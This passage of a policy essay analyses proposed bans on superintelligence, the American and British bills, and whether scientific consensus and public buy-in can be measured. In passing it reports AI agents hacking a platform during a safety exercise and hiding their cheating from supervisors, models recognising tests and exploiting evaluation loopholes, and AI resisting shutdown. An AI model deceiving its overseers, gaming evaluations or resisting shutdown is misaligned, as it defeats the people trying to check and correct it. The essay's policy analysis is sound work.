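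Sanders and Casar's danger test is the more interesting addition because it makes power over people a separate ground for the ban, whereas FLI's definitions only compare scores. The test would cover a mediocre AI mathematician that could overthrow a government, but not a brilliant one that could not take over anything. Regulators would still have to establish what a system could do without letting it try, and nobody has an accepted test for the ability to disempower humanity. The summary's word "undermining" adds to the difficulty, since a good propaganda tool might undermine a government without coming close to replacing it.

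A court could not rely on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" either. In the week that Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call. If the word were read his way, the bill would ban the whole AI industry.

### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The sponsors left out both of FLI's conditions for lifting a ban, scientific agreement and public support. Their ban on superintelligence is permanent unless a later Congress repeals it, and the bill includes no criteria for repeal.

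The permanent criminal ban proposed by Sanders and Casar drops the part of the statement that Ball disliked most, the idea of a ban "until proven safe". Ball was discussing an open letter, which is different from a criminal ban, but the proposal at least avoids setting a condition that nobody knows how to meet. However, it conflicts with the views of some of the statement's signers, who want superintelligence eventually if researchers can make it safe.

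The bill's conditions apply to a separate, temporary pause on "advanced" AI. According to Stan, the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Experts would sit on an advisory board, but the pause could end without a consensus among scientists.

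Unlike the performance test, the figure of 10^25 operations is a measurable trigger, because a company can calculate roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that it presumes carry systemic risk. But computing power is a poor guide to what a system can do, and by outside estimates GPT-4 had already passed this threshold in 2023. The pause therefore begins at about the level that FLI's open letter of March 2023 proposed, and AI has advanced beyond that level in the three and a half years since.

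The lawyer who wrote in September 2025 about defining an AGI ban expected policymakers to use a cap on computing power. A draft treaty published a few weeks later also relies on such caps, along with limits on dangerous research. Scher (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judged the plan technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it immediately, but conceded that better AI or new development methods could weaken it. If researchers learn to train the same system with a tenth of the computing power, a fixed cap no longer stops it. Someone would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would bring more ordinary systems under the law.

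### The precursor traits

The bill's most far-reaching wording is its ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is separate from its two tests for superintelligence. Sanders and Casar added the ban to stop companies before they reach superintelligence.

Del Schlangen examined this part of the text in Reason, a libertarian magazine, on 19 November 2026. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and it counts a company's internal use as deployment.

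Schlangen argues that AI already in use has these traits, and his strongest evidence comes from the bill's sponsors. Their press release for the bill said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", which is another listed trait, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If both claims are true, the bill outlaws the leading companies' current systems. He also cites METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen allows that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but he points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

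The argument also applies to other traits that he does not discuss. Roll Call lists the capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions and "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Current systems deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that when more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July, they tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Sanders's Senate office wrote that AI had recently created new viruses and that this showed it could be used to develop bioweapons. Programming agents that rewrite their own instruction files arguably modify their own functions every day.

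A press release is weaker evidence than a statute, and politicians exaggerate. "Can automate research" might mean that a model runs experiments that a person designed, and a court could decide that the bill requires more than that. Schlangen's reading of "could lead to" is harder to dispute, because nearly every advance in AI could lead to superintelligence, if superintelligence is possible at all. The six listed traits limit the phrase somewhat, but the public ones have no minimum level, so a chatbot that bluffs at poker has the capacity to deceive humans.

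Sanders and Casar followed the lawyer's advice to name things that come before the disaster, but they set no levels for them. The omission matters because the nuclear treaties that the lawyer took as a model come with quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

The word "possess" widens the ban further. Many companies publish models that anyone can download, so a student with a capable one on a laptop could possess a forbidden system. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The student could therefore face them for ignoring a serious risk that the model had one of the traits, even without wanting a superintelligence.

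The bill's provisions also become hard to reconcile. Its pause is temporary, and companies could later get charters to build advanced AI. But if every leading model already has a precursor trait, the ban on those traits would forbid all of them permanently, leaving the department almost nothing to charter. Either the sponsors meant the traits to be read much more narrowly than they wrote them, or the pause is mostly redundant.

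### The sponsors' position and the "skinny bill"

The sponsors' public remarks support both readings. According to Roll Call, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke with some excitement about medical breakthroughs, which suggests the narrow reading. A hospital's tool for reading scans is unlikely to speed up AI research or hack anything, so it would be safe even on Schlangen's account.

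At the announcement three weeks earlier, however, Casar had said that AI models had become "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". He then called on Congress to ban AI systems that are too powerful to control. Together, these statements call for a ban on existing models. If that was the aim, the bill does what Casar asked for, and Schlangen has not found a drafting error. But the bill's title refers to something more distant, and voters who hear "ban superintelligence" may reasonably think of a future machine rather than the model they used that morning.

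The plan for the new agency suggests a milder approach to dangerous traits. In the summary, Sanders and Casar have the agency supervise the removal of these traits and reserve destruction for superintelligence itself. A company could then keep a model after training it not to resist shutdown. This would answer much of the criticism if the bill's text allowed a company with a plan for removing a trait to possess the system in the meantime.

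People who worry about superintelligence disagreed about the bill. Some employees of AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the matter seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". These responses concerned how far to go and don't settle what the definition covers.

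By November Casar had narrowed his demand to a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), a process in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" on X, then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this would be a really important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans, according to Reason. His wording restored a condition, since the ban would apply "until we have better control on the situation". This is looser than FLI's consensus condition because it leaves open who decides that control has improved.

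A ban on recursive self-improvement addresses what Yudkowsky fears more directly than a ban on superintelligence does. It also requires defining only one activity, rather than listing all cognitive tasks.

That account does not exist yet. When asked on the podcast how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. Schlangen found that the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. The nearest substitute is the trait about automating or greatly accelerating AI research, which is the trait current systems most plausibly have. A skinny bill that copied it would be shorter than the September bill but would restrict the companies almost as much, because they use AI throughout their research.

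The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is S. 5493 in the Senate. It has not become law, and the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

### The UK bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article published that day, covered it alongside the American bill and connected both with fears of AI systems escaping human control. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the bill aims to prohibit superintelligence in the UK, monitor and restrict its precursors, and have the country begin leading negotiations for an international agreement. These aims do not include FLI's two conditions.

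The bill would curb AI that can seriously damage the country's security through its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", as quoted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Because this test is based on danger and does not compare AI with people, nobody has to count cognitive tasks, choose between the average person and the best specialist, or decide how large a lead is significant.

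This definition also handles Ball's example well. If his GPT-7 is as harmless as he thinks, it would be legal. If he is wrong and it could render the government ineffective, most people would probably want the law to cover it.

But the definition is too broad in another respect. A program that could only break into police and military communications and shut them down would count as "artificial superintelligence", even though it couldn't play chess, because it could seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective. Banning such a program may be a good idea, although the government might want one for its own use, but "superintelligence" is the wrong name for it.

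"Circumvent" is also a weaker requirement than "neutralise", since plenty of software helps people get around the authorities. The definition excludes ordinary tools mainly by requiring serious damage to national security, which officials would have to predict before it happened. In his speech, Sobel described superintelligent AI in more concrete terms, as capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down. A laboratory can test for each of these abilities, at least in part, but they would make a broader trigger than the definition, because a simple computer virus replicates itself.

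The bill's treatment of precursors could bring back the American problem. Even a sound definition of superintelligence does not protect useful systems if the list of precursors is too long.

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for legislation. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that on 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November. Pinsent Masons notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

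### The declarations

Declarations do not have to hold up in court, so they could have kept FLI's sentence. Team Human, a campaign fronted by popular video creators, wrote a much milder one in the autumn of 2026. Its pledge, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, says that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it" and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The pledge does not mention superintelligence, so it does not need to define it. It also sets no conditions for ending the slowdown, because a slowdown does not have to end in the way that a ban does.

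The campaign restates the 2025 demand further down the page, under "The Plan", where it links to the statement and sides with those who oppose building any "smarter-than-human AI" before scientists agree that it "can be done safely" and the public consents. This paraphrase keeps both conditions but changes nearly everything else.

"Smarter-than-human" sets no margin and no range of tasks, so it covers much more than FLI's context paragraph does. Team Human makes the consensus condition easier to meet. FLI asked for a broad consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", but Team Human changes "will" to "can" and drops "controllably". Scientists could agree that a superintelligence can be built safely with enough time and care, yet doubt that any particular company will take the time. Their agreement would satisfy Team Human's condition but not FLI's. Team Human also drops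 "strong" from the buy-in condition.

The pledge and the plan therefore call for different things. Someone who wants AI companies to go more slowly can sign the pledge in good conscience and find they have joined a campaign against building smarter-than-human AI at all. The Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, who should read them as support for a slowdown. FLI's statement was similarly confusing because its context paragraph opposed a rush while the demand below it called for a prohibition, though there the signatures at least applied to the stronger text.

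*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, presents its purpose as keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence. This aim is wider than preventing one kind of system, since people can lose charge of even a weak AI by handing it decisions they should make themselves. Its endorsers include FLI, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. Six months later the Alliance shared the worry behind the Sanders and Casar bill, which includes prison terms, but would not endorse it.

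### Ball's prediction a year later

The American bill is good evidence for Ball's criticism. He expected a legal definition to end up banning the model after next. On Schlangen's reading, the bill's precursor ban goes further than that, covering models that companies were already selling when Sanders and Casar wrote it. The performance test also has the fault Ball described, since a system that beats people at most tasks could be the scientific assistant he wants to protect.

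Better wording can only partly remove the overreach. A law against developing superintelligence has to stop the work before the system exists, so it must forbid earlier stages, which look a lot like useful AI. The earlier legislators want to act, the more harmless systems the law will cover. The precursor list therefore does more damage than the definition of superintelligence.

Ball's claim was about any definition, though, and the British bill counts against it. The bill's definition would not cover his GPT-7 if that system is as harmless as he expects. Nobody has applied the definition to a real system, and its drafters still have to deal with precursors, but the definition shows that a ban does not have to depend on how many tasks an AI is good at.

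All of these bills are also unusual in that their sponsors wrote them with little prospect of passing them. Legislators in that position can use words like "could lead to" because no company will have to comply and no prosecutor will have to prove anything. A bill that was likely to pass would go through committees, with companies, universities and government departments all asking for exemptions. It might come out narrower, or with so many exceptions that it stopped nobody. Ball was predicting what would happen in practice, and there is little evidence of that yet.

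"Automate or greatly accelerate", one of the worst phrases, already has a possible replacement. Hendrycks and colleagues described "Recursive AI" as a system that can carry out AI research without people and produce markedly better systems. That wording would exempt a coding assistant that speeds up a human researcher but still cover a system that had taken over the researcher's job. Legislators would have to decide how much improvement counts as "markedly better" and how little human help counts as none. Both thresholds would be difficult to set, but an evaluator could start measuring improvement and human help, which nobody can do with "could lead to".

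## Whether "broad scientific consensus" on safety can be measured or reached

The American and British bills both left out the consensus condition, so no legislator has had to work out what it means. Anyone applying it would have to decide whose opinion counts, how many must agree, who announces the result and what they are agreeing on. FLI's wording addresses only the last question, and it sets a stricter condition there than most readers notice.

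### "Will be done"

When Team Human changed FLI's "will be done safely" to "can", it dropped the prediction that developers would use a safe method. Suppose researchers found such a method, but it tripled the cost of training a superintelligence. A scientist might be certain that it works and still doubt that every company would pay for it. On a literal reading of FLI's wording, she would have to say that she doesn't believe superintelligence "will be done safely".

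*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) observes that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. An expert on neural networks has no special insight into whether companies will neglect safety. Economists, lawyers and people who study industrial accidents know more about that, so the statement's condition, read literally, needs a wider panel than the word "scientific" suggests.

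FLI tends to drop this half of the condition when it paraphrases the statement. In the press release, Hardin describes a ban "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable", which leaves out the developers. The signers he quotes also disagree about how safe the technology must be. Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misuse or through goals of their own, while Russell asked only for "adequate safety measures". No useful general system could literally meet Bengio's standard, because one that can teach chemistry can also help a poisoner.

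### Whose agreement counts

People who survey AI experts have defined "expert" very differently. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, wrote to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a preprint server, including social scientists who study AI. Of the respondents, 32 said their jobs did not involve AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people, required graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wanted at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI lab or a safety organisation, or three substantive research contributions on AI risk and governance.

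The choice of which group to poll could decide whether the ban is lifted. Most people in the first group work on something other than safety. The third group chose to work on risk, and Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may be more worried than experts in general. Opponents of the ban would therefore want to poll the first group, and supporters the third.

The judges' independence is another problem. Tegmark wants them to be experts who "don't have money on the line", which rules out anyone at an AI company. But company researchers are often the only people who have examined the newest systems. Casper and Mindermann's contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and several people from FLI.

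Ball inadvertently came close to answering who would announce the result. According to Shapira's transcript, he told Tegmark to imagine a law under which the Supreme Court voted publicly on whether each leading model was likely to take over the world. Ball would not support such a law, but the outcome would not worry him because he expected every justice to vote no. He fears a panel with a vaguer question, such as whether a model might be dangerous or eliminate jobs. So he seems to accept that a named body could answer a narrow question about safety, though FLI specified neither the body nor the question.

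### How a consensus gets written down

The best-known model for establishing scientific consensus is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research rather than polling climate scientists. It uses defined terms for the likelihood of its findings, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The process is slow and the result is cautious, but its official status is clear.

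The nearest equivalent in AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback on the drafts. Bengio, as chair, had final responsibility, but according to a disclaimer the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any writer or government. The report is therefore a good summary of research but poorly suited to declaring a consensus.

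Bengio and colleagues describe disagreements but don't hold votes or publish the share of contributors on each side. On jobs, they write that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect lower employment and wages. They also list gaps in the evidence and set out four scenarios for progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration. The question closest to the consensus condition is how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues write that experts' views on this vary widely, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* notes.

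A smaller group has used the words "broad consensus" for its own work. Casper, Mindermann and their co-writers drew up a list of research priorities and sent it to a 14-member steering committee, which included Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. More than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed it in Singapore in May 2026, and the writers revised it over several rounds of comments. They set no threshold for consensus and counted no votes. This works for research priorities because a participant who cares little about one topic can let it stay on the list, but a participant who thinks a system could kill everyone can't let others call it "safe" so easily. The document is also evidence that the statement's condition is unmet today, since its writers judge that the science does not yet adequately cover some severe risks.

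Saeri and colleagues did set a threshold for consensus in their Delphi study, a method in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For ratings on a five-point scale, the researchers declared a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it.

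A rule like this could be written into the consensus condition, but it would need to specify which answer experts must agree on as well as how much they must agree. Experts can agree completely that something is dangerous, or that it is "moderately safe", and neither agreement should lift a ban.

Saeri and colleagues used a workable test of consensus on who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them. They didn't apply it to how severe the risks are, because for severity they had asked each expert to spread 100 points across five outcomes, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts differed most on how many points to give catastrophe, the outcome that matters here.

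### What researchers have told the surveys

None of these surveys asked whether superintelligence will be developed safely, so the evidence is indirect.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is the largest, with 4,260 usable responses from June and July 2024. Of these researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Only 3.4% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems do what people want. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly think of AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

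The survey is weaker evidence about superintelligence than it looks. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Only 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, and they answered a year before GPT-5 came out. But the results suggest that a vote of the whole field could go against the statement's supporters. If most researchers rarely think about superintelligence, a majority might call it safe without having studied the problem.

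In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers more directly about disaster in October 2023. The forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* gives the median estimate for outcomes as bad as human extinction as about 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of this survey since 2016, so the survey could track agreement over time if it asked the right questions.

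O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. If this is correct, the consensus condition has the same problem, because "will be done safely" is a forecast. Agreement among thousands of people would be weak evidence if they can't predict the outcome. The International AI Safety Report's approach is better in this respect, because its writers start from the evidence and have to give reasons.

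Saeri and colleagues' experts were gloomier, giving an average 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or something comparable. With practical, affordable safeguards, the estimate fell to 12%. Their estimate for misaligned AI, which pursues goals people did not intend, fell by 8 points to 9% with the same kind of safeguards.

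They also gave a separate estimate for the danger that competition pushes developers to release unsafe systems. That was 16.6%, or 7% with safeguards. This is the "will be done" half of the condition, and these experts consider it nearly as serious as the technical half. (All these figures are averages of personal guesses about AI in general over five years, so they should not be read as measured risks from superintelligence.)

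### One result under different rules

Whether a scientific consensus is "broad" depends on the threshold used. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. That result would count as broad agreement under a majority or two-thirds rule, but not under a near-unanimity rule of 90%.

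How undecided people are counted can matter as much as the threshold for consensus. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Excluding the last group raises agreement to 68%.

| Survey result | Majority | Two-thirds | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% put acceptable risk before pursuing AGI directly | passes | passes | fails |
| 51% think AGI is inevitable, counting everyone | barely passes | fails | fails |
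| 68% think AGI is inevitable, leaving out the undecided | passes | passes | fails |

Neither question is about safety, but a survey on safety would involve the same choices. A bare majority seems far too weak for a decision this serious, since it would allow development while almost half the experts expected it to go wrong. A 90% rule would let a tenth of the field keep the ban in place indefinitely, and AI researchers do not agree easily. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* contrasts the signers with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers today's language models a dead end. Under a 90% rule, the signers would be the most likely to withhold agreement, not LeCun.

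Most people would probably understand "broad" to mean somewhere between two-thirds and 90% agreement. If FLI had specified a number, critics could have called it arbitrary, but signers would have known whether the condition they were supporting was difficult or impossible to meet.

### Ball's charge that testing requires building

Ball's main objection would survive any choice of number. At the launch he asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first, as Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* summarises it. In the debate he put it more carefully. Researchers can't settle the matter by speculation, he said, and must put the system in a constrained setting and study it: "You have to build at least big parts of it." The ban forbids this, so the evidence that would lift the ban can never arrive. (He expects governments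 to respond by licensing a single group to do the work, which he considers dangerous in its own right.)

If the ban covers any serious research on advanced AI, he is right, and the two parts of the statement contradict each other. But Mowshowitz reads the ban as applying only to work with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence. On that reading, most safety research could continue. Casper and Mindermann's priorities include testing whether AI systems can undermine human control, checking AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and keeping a model's written reasoning faithful enough to monitor. Researchers can do all of this on systems well short of superintelligence. They could also build "big parts" of one, since an AI that is brilliant only at mathematics doesn't meet the definition in FLI's context paragraph. The Sanders and Casar bill's ban on precursor traits,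 however, could stop much of this work.

Tegmark described one such study to Ball. Without building a superintelligence, he and three MIT students examined a popular plan for controlling one, recursive scalable oversight, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones step by step. He said that control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario.

The example offers only limited reassurance, however, because success with weak systems is much poorer evidence about a plan than failure is. A plan that fails on paper or with weak systems will probably fail with strong ones, so research short of superintelligence can rule plans out. But a plan that works with weak systems may not work later. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. A more capable system might pass every test because it recognised that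 it was being tested. Ball's objection is therefore too strong as a claim about research in general, but Ball correctly identifies a gap between the last system that researchers can safely study and the first superintelligence.

### Proof or acceptable risk

Some supporters of a ban accept Ball's point that nobody can prove a negative. Mowshowitz does not think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He wants the risk reduced to an acceptable level, as with most things, because never building one would also have large downsides. Another defender of the statement, named in his post only as Simeon, argued that developers can prove safety before building, and Mowshowitz disagrees.

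*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues for stopping superintelligence, says that literal proof of safety is probably impossible even in principle. A proof applies to a mathematical description of an AI, and that description may be wrong about the real machine or the world around it.

Acceptable risk is a better standard, but it needs a figure, and Mowshowitz says only that the risk should be "very low" and far below the present level. Tegmark pointed out in the debate that Dario Amodei had spoken of a risk of 15% to 25% and was building AI anyway. Ball replied that an honest person can never say the risk is zero, which is true but doesn't make 15% acceptable. Scientists can estimate a risk, but the public should decide how much of it everyone should bear, which may be why FLI added a second condition.

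### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

Tegmark addresses the missing figure with his approval scheme, in which independent experts would judge a company's quantitative evidence. He and Ball argued about the scheme mainly through three comparisons, and both got some details wrong.

Tegmark's example for drugs was thalidomide. Contrary to his account, US regulators had kept it off the market. When a company applied for approval in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), judged the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. In late 1961, news arrived from Europe that the drug was causing birth defects. The known American victims numbered in the tens at most, and were exposed largely through samples the company had given to doctors.

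The consensus condition could work the way Kelsey's review of thalidomide did. She withheld approval because there was too little evidence that the drug was safe. She did not have to prove that it was dangerous, nor did the company have to prove that it could never hurt anyone.

But the drug already existed, and the decisive evidence came from injured children in countries that had allowed it. Ordinary clinical trials also require a finished product, which researchers give to a few people first and then to more. This is a cautious way of learning from mistakes, which Tegmark himself argues stops working once a single mistake could kill everyone. The drug comparison shows that a regulator can put the burden of evidence on the company, but not how to get that evidence without building the product first, so it supports Ball on that point.

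Nuclear reactors are a closer comparison because their risk is calculated before they are built. Tegmark cites a limit of one meltdown in 10,000 years. In the United States, this is a benchmark of a 1-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year, set by the regulator's policy, not by statute.

Engineers reach such figures by multiplying failure rates. If a plant loses outside power once in 100 years, and its backup generators fail on one such occasion in 100, it loses both about once in 10,000 years. Engineers know these rates because pumps and generators have failed many times before. The method also assumes that the failures are independent, which they weren't at Fukushima in 2011, when the earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators.

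Both assumptions would be hard to justify for a superintelligence. There is no record of failures from which to estimate the rates, and a system that wanted to escape could defeat several safeguards at once, as the tsunami did, but deliberately. Current risk estimates are also far above the benchmark. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 9% for misaligned AI, which comes to nearly 2% a year if spread evenly over five years, almost 200 times the reactor figure. The two disasters are different and the 9% is guesswork, but large corrections would still leave a wide gap.

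Ball preferred aircraft as a comparison, because their makers have to show positive facts about the parts. He added that Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules also cover how a parts maker manages risk internally. Tegmark replied that the government mainly wants the high-level result, such as how many hours a plane flies before something fails, and lets the company work out how to achieve it.

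They were describing two parts of the same system. The FAA certifies engines separately, as Ball said, but it also certifies the whole aircraft's design. For large passenger planes, its rules require makers to show that failures which would prevent a safe landing are extremely improbable, defined in its guidance as about one in a billion flight hours. This is about as close to proving a negative as engineering gets. Ball is right that regulators don't demand certainty, but they demand evidence that a disaster is very unlikely.

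His point about components is a bigger problem for AI than for Tegmark in particular. Certifying parts works for aircraft because engineers understand how a turbine blade affects the behaviour of the plane. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network. Bengio and colleagues write that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and that pre-release tests do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. An AI regulator would therefore have to judge the whole system mostly from the outside. Aircraft makers also build and fly prototypes before certification, which again supports Ball's claim about testing.

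Russell's description of the statement as a request for adequate safety measures fits all three industries better than the word "prohibition" does. In each industry, the regulator withholds approval until the evidence is good enough, but it doesn't wait for a consensus of scientists. The FDA can approve a drug while outside experts object, and a court or a later review can correct the decision. The broad scientific consensus FLI asked for is harder to obtain than a regulator's approval, and harder to overrule.

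### Hard now, or impossible

The condition can't be met if safety must be proven mathematically, if "broad" consensus means everyone agrees, if Bengio's phrase about systems incapable of harm is taken literally, or if Stephen Fry is right that a superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition. None of these readings follows from the statement's own words.

Under the more natural reading, the condition is unmet today by any sensible standard, and hard cases would arise only later. To meet it, scientists would need a specific design to evaluate, since they can hardly agree on the safety of superintelligence in general. They would also need reason to think that results from weaker systems apply to the stronger one, and some assurance that every developer would follow the safe method, which probably requires a law and inspectors to enforce it. A consensus would also have to form quickly. O'Donovan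 and colleagues published their results about 20 months after their survey closed, when the AI that researchers had been asked about was long out of date.

People have agreed on the safety of something unprecedented before building it. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues calculated that it could not, and they went ahead with the first test in 1945. They could do this because they trusted their theory of nuclear reactions well beyond the experiments they had done. AI researchers have no comparable theory for minds more capable than their own. They may develop one, so "impossible" is too strong. Until they do, the condition will have the same effect as a ban with no end date, and Ball said at the launch that he would have kept quiet about such a ban.

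## Whether "strong public buy-in" can be measured or reached

Even if scientists agreed that companies would develop superintelligence safely, the statement's signers would want the ban to stay until there was "strong public buy-in". Pollsters measure public opinion every week, but FLI has not said what result would count, and support for a ban on advanced AI can vary by more than 40 points depending on the alternative a pollster offers.

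### What the phrase leaves open

"Public" could mean Americans or everyone alive. FLI's polls covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. A superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California would be just as dangerous to people in Nairobi, so there seems little reason to ask only Americans. Pollsters also define the American public differently, with some sampling all adults and others registered or likely voters.

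"Strong" might describe how many people agree or how firmly they agree. In an FLI poll of February 2026, 69% of likely voters agreed with a version of the statement's demand, but only 45% agreed strongly. Anyone deciding whether to lift the ban would have to choose whether to count everyone who agreed or only those who agreed strongly, and in this poll that choice determines whether there is a majority.

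The statement also doesn't say how to consult the public. In November 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to open its first nuclear power station, already built at Zwentendorf. Opponents won with 50.5%, and the plant never opened. Few people would call that strong support for either side, but a referendum has to produce a decision. The United States holds no national referendums, so Americans would have to rely on polls or Congress. A vote in Congress has legal force, and members have to defend it at the next election, but legislators sometimes pass laws that most voters dislike. Polls track opinion more closely, though respondents know their answers will have little effect.

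"Buy-in" could mean enthusiasm or just an end to resistance. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Kokotajlo recalled hearing at OpenAI that "we need to sell the public on AGI", because people would otherwise be angry and stop the company from building it. A company that sold the public on superintelligence with a big enough advertising campaign would satisfy the condition as written.

### FLI's poll at the launch

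Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for FLI between 29 September and 5 October 2025, by text message and through a panel, and weighted the sample to match the national population. The reported margin of error, 2.2 points, is the figure for a simple random sample of that size. It doesn't account for weighting, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Respondents read two descriptions before answering. "Expert-level AI" would pursue complex goals on its own and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as diagnosing patients or carrying out a business plan over several years. "Superhuman AI" would exceed the best human performance. Its description added that many researchers thought the step up from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks, and ended with the "enormous benefits" proponents expected and the "extreme risks" critics warned of.

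The closing line is balanced, but the sentence about speed leaves out researchers who expect a slow transition or none. Respondents also rated possible benefits and risks. For superhuman AI, 67% considered solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 66% considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to. Another 23% called extinction a bad reason not to develop it. Some may hold that view, but the question is confusing, and people could easily have answered "bad" to mean extinction would be bad.

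Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by how they thought AI development should go. It classed people as "not bought in" if they wanted development never to happen, or to happen only after someone had confirmed that the technology could be controlled and made safe. It classed people as "bought in" if they wanted development to proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The "ambiguous" group fell in between.

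| | Not bought in | Ambiguous | Bought in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | 64% (30% never, 34% only once safe) | 16% | 16% |
| Expert-level AI | 56% (17% never, about 40% only once safe) | 22% | 17% |

The expert-level figures contain two inconsistencies. One slide gives 57% as not bought in, which is only a rounding difference. The executive summary puts the share who are bought in at "just under 1-in-10", but the detailed results give 17%. The 17% is more likely to be right, since it appears on two slides.

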